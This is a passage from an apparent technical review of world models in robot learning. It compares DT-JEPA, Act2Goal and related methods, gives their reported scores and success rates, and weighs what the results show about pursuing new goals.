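A designer can also train a network to predict future states explicitly. Zhu distinguishes forward models, which predict an action's consequences, from inverse models, which predict which action led from one observation to another. The Trajectory Transformer predicts states alongside actions, so a program can generate possible futures with it and compare them. Predicting states did not help the Decision Transformer on the reward it was trained on, but might matter more for new objectives.

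Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this with new reward functions in *DT-JEPA*. They trained a Decision Transformer on trajectories without rewards and replaced the target return with a prediction of the future. The network computes this prediction, a vector summarising the next several steps, from the recent history. For each new reward function, the agent then collected new experience and trained further using critics. The table shows scores on the new reward functions, averaged over four simulated robots.

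| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer with a target return | 66.6 |
| Decision Transformer with a single predicted future | 75.8 |
| DT-JEPA without critics | 80.4 |
| DT-JEPA with its pretrained backbone frozen | 81.4 |
| Full DT-JEPA | 87.3 |

Predicting the future improved performance, and much of the advantage remained when the main pretrained network was kept fixed. This is reasonable evidence that knowledge learned without rewards helped with new rewards, though the comparison includes no measure of variation between training runs. The predicted future comes from the history and doesn't specify what the user wants, so a new reward affects the agent's behaviour only through further training. The result therefore isn't evidence that a fixed model can take a new objective as an input.

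*Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the goal as an input. The robot receives a picture of the desired result, such as a word written on a whiteboard. One network generates internal representations of the scenes between the current view and the goal, and a second network uses them to choose movements. The representations are close together in time at first and further apart later.

Zhou and colleagues compared the system with a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that also received goal images. In the unseen tests, the robot had to write new words, arrange desserts in unfamiliar surroundings, or put a bottle in a cup holder after training on inserting a metal part into a hole. The table gives percentage success rates before any further training.

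| Task | $\pi_{0.5}$, seen | $\pi_{0.5}$, unseen | Act2Goal, seen | Act2Goal, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing words | 23 | 20 | 93 | 90 |
| Arranging desserts | 18 | 5 | 75 | 48 |
| Inserting an object | 0 | 0 | 45 | 30 |

Here one fixed model achieved new goals given as inputs. In a simulated benchmark with unfamiliar scenes, Act2Goal also did better on three of four tasks, but it moved a can successfully in only 13% of trials, compared with 42% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Changing some of the weights later raised success on the bottle task from 30% to 90%.

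Zhou and colleagues report no version of the system without scene prediction, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from it. They did test a version without the uneven spacing of the predictions, which succeeded on 0% of long unseen words, compared with 88% for the full system. Performance on these words therefore depends heavily on how the system represents the future.

The scene predictor that Zhou and colleagues call a world model takes the goal as an input, but not an action. It predicts how the scene might change on the way to the goal, so an engineer can't use it to predict what would happen if the robot pushed a particular object. The last stage of the original training also adjusts the predictor solely to improve the robot's movements. Its knowledge of the world is therefore no more separate from the goal than in an ordinary conditioned policy.

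A model that predicts the effects of actions may still be of little use for planning. *ATM* (2026) reports that models that predict compressed representations of future states can fail when those representations don't keep the effects of different actions distinguishable. A planner comparing two actions then can't reliably determine which one leads to the goal. The paper also found that information about actions may be present in real transitions but not carry over properly to predicted ones.
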